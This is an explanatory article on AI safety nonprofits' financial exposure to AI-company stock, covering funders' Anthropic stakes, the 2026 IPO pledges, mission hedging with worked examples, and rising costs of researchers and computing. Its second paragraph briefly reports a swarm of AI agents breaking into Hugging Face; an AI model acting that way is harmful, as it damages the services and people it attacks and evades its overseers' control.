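# AI-company shares in the endowments of AI safety organizations

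## What it means for a safety organization to hold AI stock, and who does

A small field of nonprofits works to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Some test AI models for dangerous abilities, and others do technical research or press governments for rules. A handful of large donors fund much of this work. Most of these donors made their fortunes in technology, and part of the donors' wealth is now in shares of the companies whose products the nonprofits are meant to scrutinize. People who agree about the dangers of AI differ over whether the nonprofits should own such shares or take money from people who do, which is a question of both investment policy and ethics.

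In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two main outside groups to analyze the breach, including Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their makers. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that Redwood received a $36 million grant in November 2025 from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker. Most of the money Coefficient has given away comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The couple invested early in Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, and moved that stake to a nonprofit in 2025.

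Nothing suggests that the stake affected Redwood's analysis, and it's unclear whether any money from the shares has reached Redwood. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We’re definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." If Anthropic does well, the couple's charities will have more to spend on safety, perhaps just when AI is becoming more dangerous. But the shares also give people who fund outside scrutiny of AI companies an interest in how well one of those companies does. Selling the shares would end that interest but give up any further gain.

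A *safety organization* is a nonprofit whose mission is to reduce the risks of advanced AI through research, evaluation, advocacy or grants. An *evaluator* is a safety organization that tests the models or practices of AI developers and reports on them. The best-known evaluator is METR, which measures the length and difficulty of the tasks an AI model can complete. An *AI developer* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains frontier models, the most capable models of their day. *AI stock* (or AI equity) means shares in AI developers and in the companies that supply their chips and computing. The shares may trade on a public exchange, as those of the chipmaker Nvidia do, or be private, as Anthropic's were until November 2026.

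An *endowment* is a pool of invested assets whose value or returns pay for an organization's work over time. Universities, for example, spend a few percent of theirs each year and leave the rest invested. A young research group often has no endowment, only a cash reserve and hopes for another grant. In that case, the relevant endowment belongs to its *funder*, the foundation, fund or individual whose grants pay for the work.

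### Four routes to exposure

At least one funder in the field bought AI stock very early. The EA Forum's entry on Anthropic lists the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019, among the buyers in the company's first two funding rounds, of $124 million and $580 million. The EA Forum is the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which urges people to use evidence to do the most good per dollar. The Center later took the name Polaris Ventures, and had assets of around $200 million in July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. It now operates as Macroscopic Ventures, which gave away around $30 million in 2025. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists both Anthropic rounds among its past investments, but it is unclear whether the organization still holds the shares.

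A nonprofit can also receive AI stock as a gift. In the United States, a donor who gives shares that have risen in value usually avoids the tax on the gain, so people whose wealth is mostly in stock have good reason to give stock. The charity can then sell the shares or keep them. Sometimes it can't sell for a while because the shares are private or a contract restricts their transfer, so it becomes an investor in an AI company regardless of its investment policy. Many donors instead use a donor-advised fund. They give shares to an account at a sponsoring charity, take the tax deduction, and recommend grants from the account later.

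Far more common is exposure through grants. A research group may own no shares in anything and still depend on AI stock, because its funder's ability to pay rises and falls with the stock. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, estimated in early 2025 that over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, by way of what is now Coefficient Giving. Safety nonprofits have already learned once what this sort of dependence can do. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and led Anthropic's second funding round, also financed a grantmaker called the Future Fund. As Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* recounted, FTX's collapse in 2022 burned nonprofits that had counted on the Future Fund's promised grants. The asset in that case was cryptocurrency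 and the cause was fraud, so it's a poor forecast of what AI stock will do, but the grantees had no more say over FTX's books than a grantee today has over a funder's portfolio. (Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI, which discloses the fact in the same article.)

An organization can also hold AI stock through a broad index fund, which owns nearly every large listed company in proportion to its market value. An organization that puts its reserves in one owns some Nvidia, Google and Microsoft stock without having chosen to, and the fund's rules, rather than the organization's board, determine how much.

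An organization's options for reducing its exposure to AI stock depend heavily on how that exposure arises. A board that bought shares can sell them, and a board with an index fund can switch to one that excludes AI companies. A grantee can't sell shares that its funder owns, but it can decline the grant or look for other funders. A policy of holding no AI stock would therefore leave a typical research group about as dependent on AI companies' fortunes as before if its main funder kept its shares.

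### Stakes in the hands of funders

Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. He and Tuna transferred their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025. That November, Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reported that the stake was worth $500 million and that they had transferred it to reinvest the returns.

Later figures are much larger. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* drew on estimates by Forbes, which had put the donated holding at up to 0.8% of Anthropic. A 0.8% stake would be worth over $7 billion at the $965 billion valuation of the company's May 2026 funding round, and $12 billion at the roughly $1.5 trillion valuation of its November listing, although the shares Anthropic has issued since the estimate will have reduced the percentage. These figures don't establish that the stake's value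 grew fourteenfold or more, because the $500 million is an estimate of what the stake was worth, while 0.8% is an upper limit on its size and the actual holding could be much smaller.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to AI safety work, led Anthropic's first funding round and joined the second. The size of his current holding doesn't appear to be public. He is perhaps the clearest example among large individual donors of someone who backed an AI developer and its would-be critics at the same time.

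The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds by far the largest block of AI stock in charitable hands. It owns about 26% of the company, worth some $220 billion at OpenAI's spring 2026 valuation of roughly $850 billion. The Foundation is also a funder, and Berger told Smith that its interests overlap with Coefficient's and that "AI resilience" is one of the Foundation's big areas. For scale, Coefficient expected to give away about $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, including AI safety.

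### Anthropic's listing and the pledged shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public, was the largest on record. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* put the offering at 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81 billion and a company valuation of around $1.5 trillion. Investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February. The listing matters to safety organizations because people connected with Anthropic have promised a large part of their shares to charity, and publicly traded shares are much easier to give, price and sell.

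The largest pledge comes from Anthropic's seven founders, who have all promised to donate 80% of their equity. Transformer calculated that this was worth $37.8 billion at the February valuation. At the IPO price it was worth $112 billion, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic's IPO documents, the pledges have no legal force and the founders can withdraw them. It added that at least 50 current and former employees have separately promised to donate a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can, whose members make that pledge for life.

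Anthropic also matches shares that employees pledge to charities of their choice, adding three for every one from longer-serving employees and one for every one from newer staff. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), about half of the company's employees take part. Anthropic set aside more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before the end of September. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, citing TechCrunch estimates, put the employees' pledges at about $23 billion and the company's contribution at about $53 billion. The actual sums depend on whether employees follow through and on the share price when they do.

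In October 2026 Anthropic announced another vehicle, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which would receive 5% of the company's shares, or nearly 850 million shares worth about $80 billion at $95 each. Qazinform's *Anthropic pledges shares for public good* noted that the plan needed stockholder approval, that the board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by half, and that Anthropic had ruled out using the equity for lobbying or political donations. UA.News, writing after the IPO, treated the transfer as complete.

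Anthropic owns the fund outright and set it up as a limited liability company. In Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026), Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, says that a foundation must give away 5% of its assets each year, while this fund doesn't have to give away anything. He adds that Anthropic could take all the money back. Until the fund makes grants, it seems fairer to count its shares as Anthropic's own money than as an endowment.

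Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good", counting the founders' pledges, the match and the fund. No one knows how much of this will reach AI safety. Employees can choose their own charities, and global health and animal welfare groups are preparing for the money too.

Very little of this stock can be sold quickly. Most people who owned Anthropic shares before the IPO are under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a fixed period afterwards. Mint reported that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% once the company has published its first quarterly results. After that, most of them need a 10b5-1 plan, a written schedule that sets the number of shares, price and date of each sale in advance. Many will have to wait at least 60 days between making the plan and selling.

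Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists the lock-up dates from an earlier version of the prospectus, when the company planned to offer only 825 million shares. One release of up to 3 billion shares comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is sooner, so by mid-May at the latest. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that about 22% of the locked shares could be free to sell by early May. The founders cannot sell most of their stock for 365 days. According to the KSL story, many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

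The dollar values attached to the pledges are provisional because they are based on prices from the first days of trading, when only about 6% of the company was available to buy and sell. The stock closed 17% above its issue price on the first day, then fell by as much as 10% before the market opened on the second.

The shares that Anthropic contributes to the match belong to a separate class, called Class N. The company also sold Class N shares privately alongside the IPO. Those shares fall outside the lock-up, but they are restricted securities, which holders can resell only under extra legal conditions. If the same conditions apply to the matching shares, a charity that would rather have cash may have to hold AI stock for some time.

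### Gaps in what is known

The nonprofit that received Moskovitz and Tuna's shares remains unidentified. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the couple had moved the stake to an undisclosed nonprofit to avoid personally profiting, KSL reported. According to Protos, Moskovitz has said that the shares are "entirely in our foundation", and Berger has written that they did not literally go to Coefficient Giving. "Our foundation" would ordinarily mean Good Ventures, but Anthropic doesn't appear in Good Ventures' latest available tax filing. That filing reports $10.1 billion in assets and lists hundreds of public stocks by name, but it groups private investments into generic categories. There are other candidates, because Coefficient is a limited liability company with several affiliated tax-exempt nonprofits, as The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna* explained.

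These accounts may well be compatible, since the filing could cover a period before the transfer or include the shares in one of its generic categories. The holder's identity still matters because it determines who decides when to sell, whether the 5% payout rule applies, and whether the proceeds will go to safety work at all. Fortune's description of a vehicle that reinvests its returns doesn't settle any of these questions.

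As far as published reporting shows, no operating safety organization, meaning one that does research, evaluation or advocacy itself, has publicly disclosed a direct stake in an AI developer. This is limited evidence that they hold none. A $10 billion foundation can report its private investments without naming the companies, so a smaller nonprofit's stake could easily go unnoticed, and an ordinary index fund would attract no attention. In its conflict policy, which is about payment, METR says it has never taken money for assessments that identify a company. Developers do give it free use of their models, however, and critics dispute its independence because of who funds it.

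Evaluators also have a practical reason not to own AI stock directly. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, it recommended that large developers commission independent bodies to review their safety claims and required that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision (and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei), has acknowledged that the company's employees could become "a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do such reviews. From spring 2027, some of those donations may arrive as Anthropic shares, and a would-be reviewer that accepts them will own part of the company until it can sell them.

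## The case for holding extra AI stock: mission hedging

The economist Brigitte Roth Tran has argued that some charities should buy more shares in companies whose products they fight, though a charity that owns such shares will usually want to sell them. In this strategy, which she called *mission hedging*, a charity holds more of an asset than an ordinary investor would because the asset gains value when the charity's problem gets worse. Her example is a foundation that fights lung cancer and holds extra tobacco stock. When smoking rises, tobacco shares tend to rise too, so the foundation has more money when it has more smokers to reach. When smoking falls, the shares lose value, but the foundation also has less work to do.

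Roth Tran set out the argument in three versions of a paper called *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*: a 2015 draft from the University of California, San Diego; a 2017 Federal Reserve working paper with the full model; and a 2019 article in the journal *AER: Insights*. Foundations had usually dealt with objectionable companies in one of two ways. Some divested, meaning they sold the shares or refused to hold them. Others took what she calls the firewall approach, in which investment managers seek the best financial return without regard to the mission and grantmakers spend the proceeds.

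Roth Tran argued that both groups overlook the possibility that a company's share price rises and falls with the problem the foundation exists to solve. If it does, a foundation with a firewall will hold too few of the company's shares, and one that divests will hold even fewer.

In *Mission insurance* (2019), an American Economic Association article based on an interview with her, she compared the strategy to an insurance policy. If a tobacco company manages to weaken the laws on cigarette advertising, its shares go up, and an anti-smoking foundation that owns some of them can use the gain to fight back. The comparison is helpful, but a homeowner on average gets back less from fire insurance than the premiums cost, while a foundation that buys tobacco shares may well earn a normal return on average. The foundation does give up diversification, so its budget will swing more from year to year.

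### The model step by step

The foundation in Roth Tran's model starts with an endowment, *a*₀, and faces an initial level of some harmful activity, *b*₀. For the lung-cancer foundation, *b*₀ is the initial amount of smoking. The foundation divides its endowment among assets such as tobacco shares and an index fund.

A shock, good or bad, then changes the level of harmful activity from *b*₀ to *b*₁ and also determines each asset's return. For instance, a court ruling in favor of cigarette makers could raise both smoking and the price of tobacco shares. If *r*ₚ is the return on the foundation's whole portfolio, its endowment is now *a*₁ = *a*₀(1 + *r*ₚ).

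The foundation observes how much money it has, *a*₁, and the level of harmful activity, *b*₁, then spends all of *a*₁ on reducing the harm. Roth Tran writes the level that remains as *b*₂ = *y*(*a*₁, *b*₁), where *y* describes how well the spending works. More money always lowers *b*₂, although each extra dollar may achieve less than the one before.

Before the shock, the foundation divides its endowment to maximize expected utility, E[*U*(*b*₂)]. *U* measures how good the foundation considers the outcome, and it rises as the remaining harm falls. E is the average over all possible shocks, weighted by their probability. Money doesn't appear in *U* because the foundation, unlike an ordinary investor, doesn't want a larger portfolio for its own sake. It values a dollar only for the harm that dollar can prevent, which may differ from one state of the world to another.

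Suppose now that the foundation moves a little money from one asset, *k*, into another, *j*. Roth Tran shows that, for an endowment of 1, expected utility changes at the rate

E[*U*_A] × E[*r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ] + (βⱼ − βₖ) × Cov(*U*_A, *r*_m − *r*_f) + Cov(*U*_A, εⱼ − εₖ)

The symbols mean the following:

- *U*_A is the marginal value of money, or how much one more dollar improves the outcome. It varies with the state of the world.
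- *r*ⱼ and *r*ₖ are the returns on the two assets, *r*_m is the return on the stock market as a whole, and *r*_f is the return on a safe asset such as a government bond.
- βⱼ and βₖ (beta) measure how strongly each asset moves with the market. An asset with a beta of 2 tends to rise by two percentage points for each point that the market gains over the safe asset.
- εⱼ and εₖ (epsilon) are the parts of each asset's return that have nothing to do with the market, such as the effect of a lawsuit against one company.
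- Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high at the same time and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low.

The expression adds up the effects of expected return, market risk and firm-specific risk. Expected return matters here as it does for any investor, because if *j* earns more than *k* on average, the foundation will have more to spend.

Market risk can count for or against an asset, depending on the mission. In Roth Tran's example, a charity that trains unemployed people has the most to do in a recession, when markets are usually down, so it should prefer assets with a low beta. A charity that protects open land from developers may want a high beta, because construction speeds up when markets boom.

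Investors normally reduce firm-specific risk by holding many companies, since they can expect no extra return for bearing it. But if a tobacco company's shares do especially well in the years when the lung-cancer foundation most needs money, Cov(*U*_A, εⱼ − εₖ) is positive, and the foundation gains by bearing this risk as a mission hedge. It should keep buying the shares until the three effects sum to zero. In an extreme case they never do, and the foundation should put its whole endowment into those shares.

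### Why a dollar might be worth more when things go badly

The argument holds only if money does more good when the problem is worse. This isn't true of every problem, but Roth Tran describes two conditions that can make it true.

One is rising marginal damage, where each additional unit of harm does more damage than the last. Her example is the loss of a species' habitat. Losing the first patch of forest does the species little damage, but losing the last patch wipes it out, so a dollar that saves one patch is worth far more when few remain.

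The other condition is that the intervention's effect grows with the problem. Imagine an advertising campaign that costs $1 million and persuades 2% of smokers to quit. In a city with 100,000 smokers, it gets 2,000 people to quit. If the number of smokers doubles, the same campaign gets 4,000 to quit for the same money.

Many charitable programs don't work like this. A charity that replaces people's fast food with fresh food can buy the same number of meals whether fast-food sales are up or down. Unless each additional fast-food meal does more damage than the last, a dollar does no more good when those sales are high. Extra shares in fast-food companies would then make the charity's budget less predictable and bring no benefit.

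### A worked example

A hypothetical safety funder has an endowment of $100 million. AI progress over the next few years is equally likely to be fast or slow. AI stock gains 60% if progress is fast and loses 40% if it is slow, while an index fund gains 10% in both cases. Both investments have an expected return of 10%, so a cautious investor who cared only about money would hold no AI stock.

The funder spends everything once it knows which state has occurred. The good it does is the logarithm of its spending, so each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. It believes safety work matters more when AI moves fast, so it weights this good by 2 in the fast state and 1 in the slow state.

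If the funder puts a share *s* of its endowment into AI stock, it will have 110 + 50*s* to spend in the fast state and 110 − 50*s* in the slow one. Raising *s* moves dollars from the slow state to the fast one, and the funder should raise it until the last dollar does as much good in either state. That dollar is worth 2/(110 + 50*s*) in the fast state and 1/(110 − 50*s*) in the slow one. These are equal when *s* is 110/150, or about 73%, which gives the funder 147 to spend if progress is fast and 73 if it is slow.

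| Share in AI stock | Spending if fast | Spending if slow | Gain if fast-state weight is 2 | Gain if weights are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 110 | 110 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 122.5 | 97.5 | +3.2% | −0.6% |
| 50% | 135 | 85 | +5.2% | −2.6% |
| 73% | 147 | 73 | +5.8% | −5.7% |
| 100% | 160 | 60 | +4.9% | −10.9% |

A gain of 5.8% means that a funder holding only the index fund would need an endowment of 105.8 instead of 100 to do as much good. In the terms of Roth Tran's model, all of the benefit comes from the link between the AI stock's own ups and downs and the value of money. Expected return contributes nothing because the two assets earn the same on average, and market risk contributes nothing because the index fund, which stands for the market, doesn't vary.

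The result depends heavily on giving the fast state a weight of 2. With equal weights, the best share of AI stock is zero. It rises to 20% if the fast state has a weight of 1.2, and to 110% with a weight of 3, which would require borrowing. If money does half as much good in the fast state as in the slow one, the funder should bet against AI stock.

A funder can also lose by getting the weight wrong. If it holds 73% because it believes in a weight of 2, it gains 5.8% if it's right and loses 5.7% if the true weights are equal. Holding 25% would give it more than half of the possible gain, with a potential loss of only 0.6%. A funder that thought weights of 2 and 1 equally likely should hold 44%. So even a funder that accepts the whole argument has reason to hold less AI stock than the headline figure.

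The best share also depends on expected return. If AI stock returned 50% in the fast state and −50% in the slow one, it would earn ten percentage points less than the index fund on average, and the best share would drop from 73% to about 31%. If the shortfall were about 17 points, the funder should hold no AI stock. The example also overstates the case for mission hedging in one respect, because a real index fund already contains AI stock and would do better in the fast state.

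### From tobacco to AI

Roth Tran's own examples were industries such as tobacco, fossil fuels and meat. Hauke Hillebrandt applied the idea to AI in *Generalized 'mission hedging'* (2018). He also extended it beyond foundations and their endowments, arguing that anyone can hedge a mission with whatever resources they have. For example, someone who fears an authoritarian party might build a career inside it and later use that position to restrain the party. He suggested that donors who worry about AI buy shares in large technology companies and give the profits to organizations that work on AI safety.

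He illustrated the general idea with a climate fund of $1 million. In a world with mild warming, oil shares earn the fund $10,000, and each $1,000 it spends buys 10 years of healthy life. In a world with severe warming, the shares earn $60,000, and each $1,000 buys 100 years. A diversified portfolio would earn $50,000 in either world. If the two worlds are equally likely, a fund holding oil shares earns less on average ($35,000 against $50,000) but buys more years of healthy life (3,050 against 2,750).

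The oil shares come out ahead in this example because Hillebrandt assumed that money is ten times as effective in the severe world, a number he chose for illustration. With his other figures unchanged, the diversified portfolio does better whenever the ratio is below four. A dollar for AI safety might do four times as much good under fast progress as under slow progress, but it's hard to be confident that it would. An AI hedge might be worthwhile at a lower ratio, because Hillebrandt's example assumes a large loss of average return, and AI stock might not involve one.

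Hillebrandt also thought that a hedge works best when the company causes the harm, as tobacco companies do. Makers of medical devices may sell more when people are sicker, but their sales can also rise for other reasons. Roth Tran's model requires only that returns move with the need for money, whatever the reason. She mentions a maker of tobacco-related medical devices as a possible substitute for tobacco shares. The difference matters little for a safety funder, because the obvious shares to buy are those of AI developers and chipmakers, which contribute directly to AI progress. Their share prices may still not follow the need for safety money closely enough, because an AI company can also profit from products that endanger no one.

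He had two reservations about extreme risks. Mission hedging seemed more promising to him in a slow takeoff, where AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it over years instead of days or weeks, because there must be time for the shares to rise and for their owner to sell them and spend the money usefully. He also warned that the value of money might climb for a while and then fall. In the climate case, oil shares could keep rising after it's too late to prevent disaster, so the fund would have the most money when spending it could help least.

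*Why safety money might matter more when AI moves fast*

A later essay, *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, explains in more detail why a dollar might be worth more when AI moves fast. It compares safety research to drawing ideas from an urn. Any idea might be the crucial one, and researchers try the most promising first. If powerful AI is decades away, they will make many draws, and someone else would probably have eventually found any idea that a grant pays for today. If it is only a few years away, they will make few draws, and each will matter more. On this view, the value of money rises in proportion to the speed of AI progress, as mission hedging requires.

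The essay also describes an opposite case, which it calls *mission leverage*. Suppose that powerful AI goes well only if researchers finish a fixed amount of safety work before it arrives, and that partial work achieves nothing. Faster progress makes them less likely to finish in time, so an extra dollar could be worth less in the fast state. A funder who believed this should hold less AI stock than a normal investor, to have more money in the slow state, where it could still determine whether the work is finished in time.

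The urn seems closer to how research works, since unfinished work often helps someone, and few people in the field think of safety as a fixed quota. But the essay describes its assumptions about the value of money as basically made up. Overall, it argues mostly against hedging AI progress, partly because AI stock may track that progress only loosely. It does show that the weight in the worked example is a judgment about how safety work succeeds, which can't be made from stock prices alone.

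Mission hedging doesn't depend on optimism about AI stock, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone who thinks other investors underrate AI has a reason to buy the shares even if they never give any money away. The funder in the worked example expects AI stock to do no better than the index fund and still puts most of its money in AI stock. One holding can be both a hedge and a bet that AI is underrated. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's stake in Anthropic would act as a partial hedge if the nonprofit that now holds it spends the gains on AI safety, whatever their reasons for investing.

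### Roth Tran's own limits

In the abstract of her working paper, Roth Tran wrote that doubling down, or buying extra shares in companies a foundation opposes, raises expected utility if returns increase with the harmful activity. By the 2019 article, she wrote that foundations "may benefit". She found little agreement among researchers about how large the various costs and benefits are, and concluded that each foundation has to weigh them for its own case, rather than advising foundations in general to buy such shares. She also observed that foundations don't generally practice mission hedging, so there is no record of how it has worked.

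Her full model includes three possible drawbacks of owning objectionable shares. Donors may give less, the investment may help the company do more harm, and the foundation's people may hate profiting from the company. The AEA interview article illustrates the last with an anti-tobacco group whose founder lost both parents to lung cancer. Such a group may find tobacco shares too distasteful to consider, whatever the expected benefit.

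Many foundations don't rely on donations. Roth Tran calculated from 2011 tax returns that 64% of American private foundations received none. Safety organizations that do research or evaluation are much more vulnerable because they depend on grants. A research group that bought AI stock might lose more in donations than it could gain from the hedge.

She suggested that foundations worried about a backlash explain the strategy publicly or use stock options, which pay out when a share price rises but don't require owning the share. Neither would help an evaluator that must have no financial interest in the developer it reviews, since an option on Anthropic's shares is also a financial interest in Anthropic.

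She found only limited evidence that buying shares on the stock market, at the scale mission hedging would involve, affects what companies do. Hillebrandt added that this finding doesn't extend to start-ups, where an investor's money may fund something that would not otherwise exist. Buying Nvidia's shares on the stock market is therefore easier to justify than joining Anthropic's first funding round would have been.

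Mission hedging also works less well if investors expect the foundation's work to hurt the companies whose shares it holds. Suppose investors know an anti-smoking foundation will use its tobacco profits to get smokers to quit. They'll expect any jump in smoking to bring a larger campaign against it, so tobacco shares will rise less on the news, leaving the foundation with smaller gains when it needs them. Roth Tran contrasts this with research on capturing carbon dioxide, which could succeed without reducing oil companies' sales. AI safety includes both kinds of work. A method that makes models more reliable might even help developers sell them, while a campaign for strict limits on training could hurt their profits. But the effect on share prices is likely to be small for now, because safety budgets are tiny compared with the companies' value.

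She also saw a risk that staff whose salaries come from an endowment full of tobacco shares might put less effort into fighting tobacco companies. She mentions this only in a footnote in the working paper, perhaps because most foundations fund others to do that work. The risk is more serious for an organization whose main work is judging companies it owns shares in.

Finally, the strategy suits only foundations with a specific cause. "This is a specific strategy for specific foundations," Roth Tran told the AEA. Universities have broad educational aims, so oil shares don't usefully hedge their missions, and divestment may still be the right choice for them. A foundation with several causes can move money toward whichever problem gets worse, but Roth Tran expected the benefit of hedging any one of them to be smaller. By that reasoning, a funder that gives only to AI safety has a stronger case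 for extra AI stock than Coefficient Giving, which spreads its grants over many causes.

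## The case for holding AI stock to cover costs that rise with AI

A safety organization competes with AI developers for researchers and computing power, so when the developers do well, it may have to pay more for the same work. It could hold AI stock to help cover the extra cost. Similarly, airlines sometimes buy contracts that gain value when oil prices rise, because their fuel bills go up even though flying is no more important than before.

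The argument from costs, or *cost matching*, rests on the claim that a dollar buys less safety work when AI moves fast. Mission hedging, as in Roth Tran's model, instead depends on a dollar doing more good at those times. Someone could therefore accept cost matching while believing that the world needs the same amount of safety work at any speed of progress.

But higher prices alone don't justify the hedge. Suppose a funder spends *S* dollars on research at a price of *p* per unit, and the good it does is the logarithm of the research it buys, log(*S*/*p*). This equals log *S* − log *p*, so one more dollar adds about 1/*S* whatever the price. If the price doubles, the dollar buys half as much research, but each further unit is worth twice as much because the funder's total research has also halved. The hypothetical $100 million funder with equal weights on fast and slow progress should therefore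 still hold no AI stock, even if it expects research to cost more when progress is fast.

Cost matching is more useful to an organization that can't easily shrink than to a grantmaker that can fund fewer projects. An evaluator, for example, may need a certain number of engineers before it can test a new model at all. If it has $10 million and those engineers cost $5 million, it has $5 million left for everything else. If prices rose 50%, the engineers would cost $7.5 million, leaving only $2.5 million. On the same logarithmic assumption, an extra dollar would then be twice as valuable.

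### Researchers' pay

Pay is the largest cost for most research groups, and at least one evaluator now offers salaries close to the developers'. In March 2026, METR advertised research jobs with a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000 and was open to paying exceptional people much more. A similar advertisement in April 2025 gave a range of $158,000 to $276,000. Both ends of the range rose by about 60%, but METR has since merged some roles, so the two advertisements may not describe quite the same job.

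METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", and OpenAI's advertisements support this. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) offered $295,000 to $445,000 for work on AI systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend. The job also came with equity, which a nonprofit can't offer. That equity becomes more valuable when OpenAI does, and a nonprofit that wants to match the total pay has to make up the difference in cash.

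Other safety organizations pay far less. In their *Research Engineer* advertisements, the Center for AI Safety offered $140,000 to $200,000 and FAR.AI offered $80,000 to $175,000. Differences in seniority and location may explain some of the gap. But these groups evidently hire people without matching OpenAI's salaries, so their costs may not rise much when OpenAI pays more.

Rising share prices could even make some researchers cheaper to hire. Anthropic employees who have each sold several million dollars of stock can afford a large pay cut, and some will probably want to work for a nonprofit. It's hard to know whether this effect will outweigh the developers' higher offers.

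Even a large raise may be small compared with the value of the work. Zach Stein-Perlman, who researches priorities for large donors, has guessed that a year of one safety researcher's work could be worth around $10 million in extra donations, depending on the person. If that is roughly right, raising a salary from $300,000 to $400,000 is no reason to stop hiring. The organization still has to find the extra $100,000, but it can make a good case to a funder. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, encourages grantees to consider larger budgets for both salaries and computing.

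### Computing for experiments

Safety researchers rent chips to run experiments and buy tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers measure and charge for model use. A theft at METR gives some idea of how large these bills can be. An attacker stole a key to METR's account for public models and used up credits worth about $600,000 in three weeks (METR, 2026). METR was slow to notice, partly because its own evaluations routinely use large volumes of tokens. At the thief's rate, a year of use would cost about $10 million.

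Developers' computing bills are growing quickly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. OpenAI is buying much more computing, so the increase doesn't mean that the price of computing tripled. Epoch notes that AI chips are improving rapidly in price and energy efficiency.

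The price of a given level of AI ability usually falls fast. Within a year or two of the release of a developer's best model, a much cheaper model can often do the same tasks. A group that studies how small models work internally might therefore see its computing bill fall during an AI boom, in which case it would not need AI stock to hedge against a rise in that bill.

An evaluator can't save money this way because it has to test each new model at the current price. Tests also tend to get longer as models improve. METR is developing a new version of its main test because the best models have nearly outgrown the current one, and it wants to run more evaluations, faster. Its computing bill could therefore rise even if the price per token falls. Part of that increase would come from doing more work, though, and expecting to need more work when AI advances quickly is already the argument for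 mission hedging.

### Buying AI labor in bulk

Safety organizations may eventually pay for large amounts of research done by AI systems, which could cost far more than the whole field spends today. One writer on AI philanthropy estimated that donors would give AI safety nonprofits about $1.6 billion in 2026, including $1.2 billion from Coefficient Giving. The writer presents this and the figures that follow as uncertain guesses.

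The estimate of current spending at least looks reasonable. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the charitable grants platform Manifund, covers 13 funders that expected to give about $1.85 billion in total, including $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Manifund warns that many of its figures are also guesses and that it counts some money twice. Coefficient itself expected to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025. These commitments can cover several years, so the nonprofits' spending in 2026 may be lower.

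The writer then estimates how much money would fund all of these nonprofits until superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If spending starts at $1.5 billion a year and grows by 60% annually while investments double every year, about $7 billion today would be enough. Money set aside for a later year has more time to grow, so each year's spending requires only 80% as much money today as the previous year's. The total needed today therefore stays finite however long superintelligence takes.

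This result depends heavily on investments growing faster than costs. At a return of 70% a year, the same calculation gives about $25 billion. At 60% or less, no fixed sum would be enough if superintelligence took long enough to arrive. Few investors have doubled their money every year for long, so $7 billion seems optimistic unless spending grows more slowly too.

The writer thinks that AI safety philanthropy will eventually have more than $100 billion in today's money, far more than the nonprofits need. Donors could spend the rest on computing power during an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems do most AI research and progress speeds up sharply. They would use it to run AI systems that do safety research, and to run the experiments for that research. The writer tentatively favors spending tens of billions of dollars this way, but isn't sure that donors could buy the computing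 power or use it well.

Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode with the researchers Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, makes a similar case. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would remove the hiring problems that slow organizations' growth, and that investments could multiply 10 to 100 times before donors need to spend them. MacAskill worries that the argument might fail if philanthropists can learn to spend well only through slow, real-world experience. Coefficient puts more weight on giving early. It argues that money organizations receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

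If donors do wait, AI stock could be a sensible place to keep the money. During an intelligence explosion, developers with enormous budgets would be bidding for the same chips as safety organizations, and whatever raised the price of computing would probably raise chipmakers' share prices too. But owning Nvidia stock doesn't entitle a fund to Nvidia's chips, so it could make a large profit and still find that developers had already bought everything available.

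### A worked example

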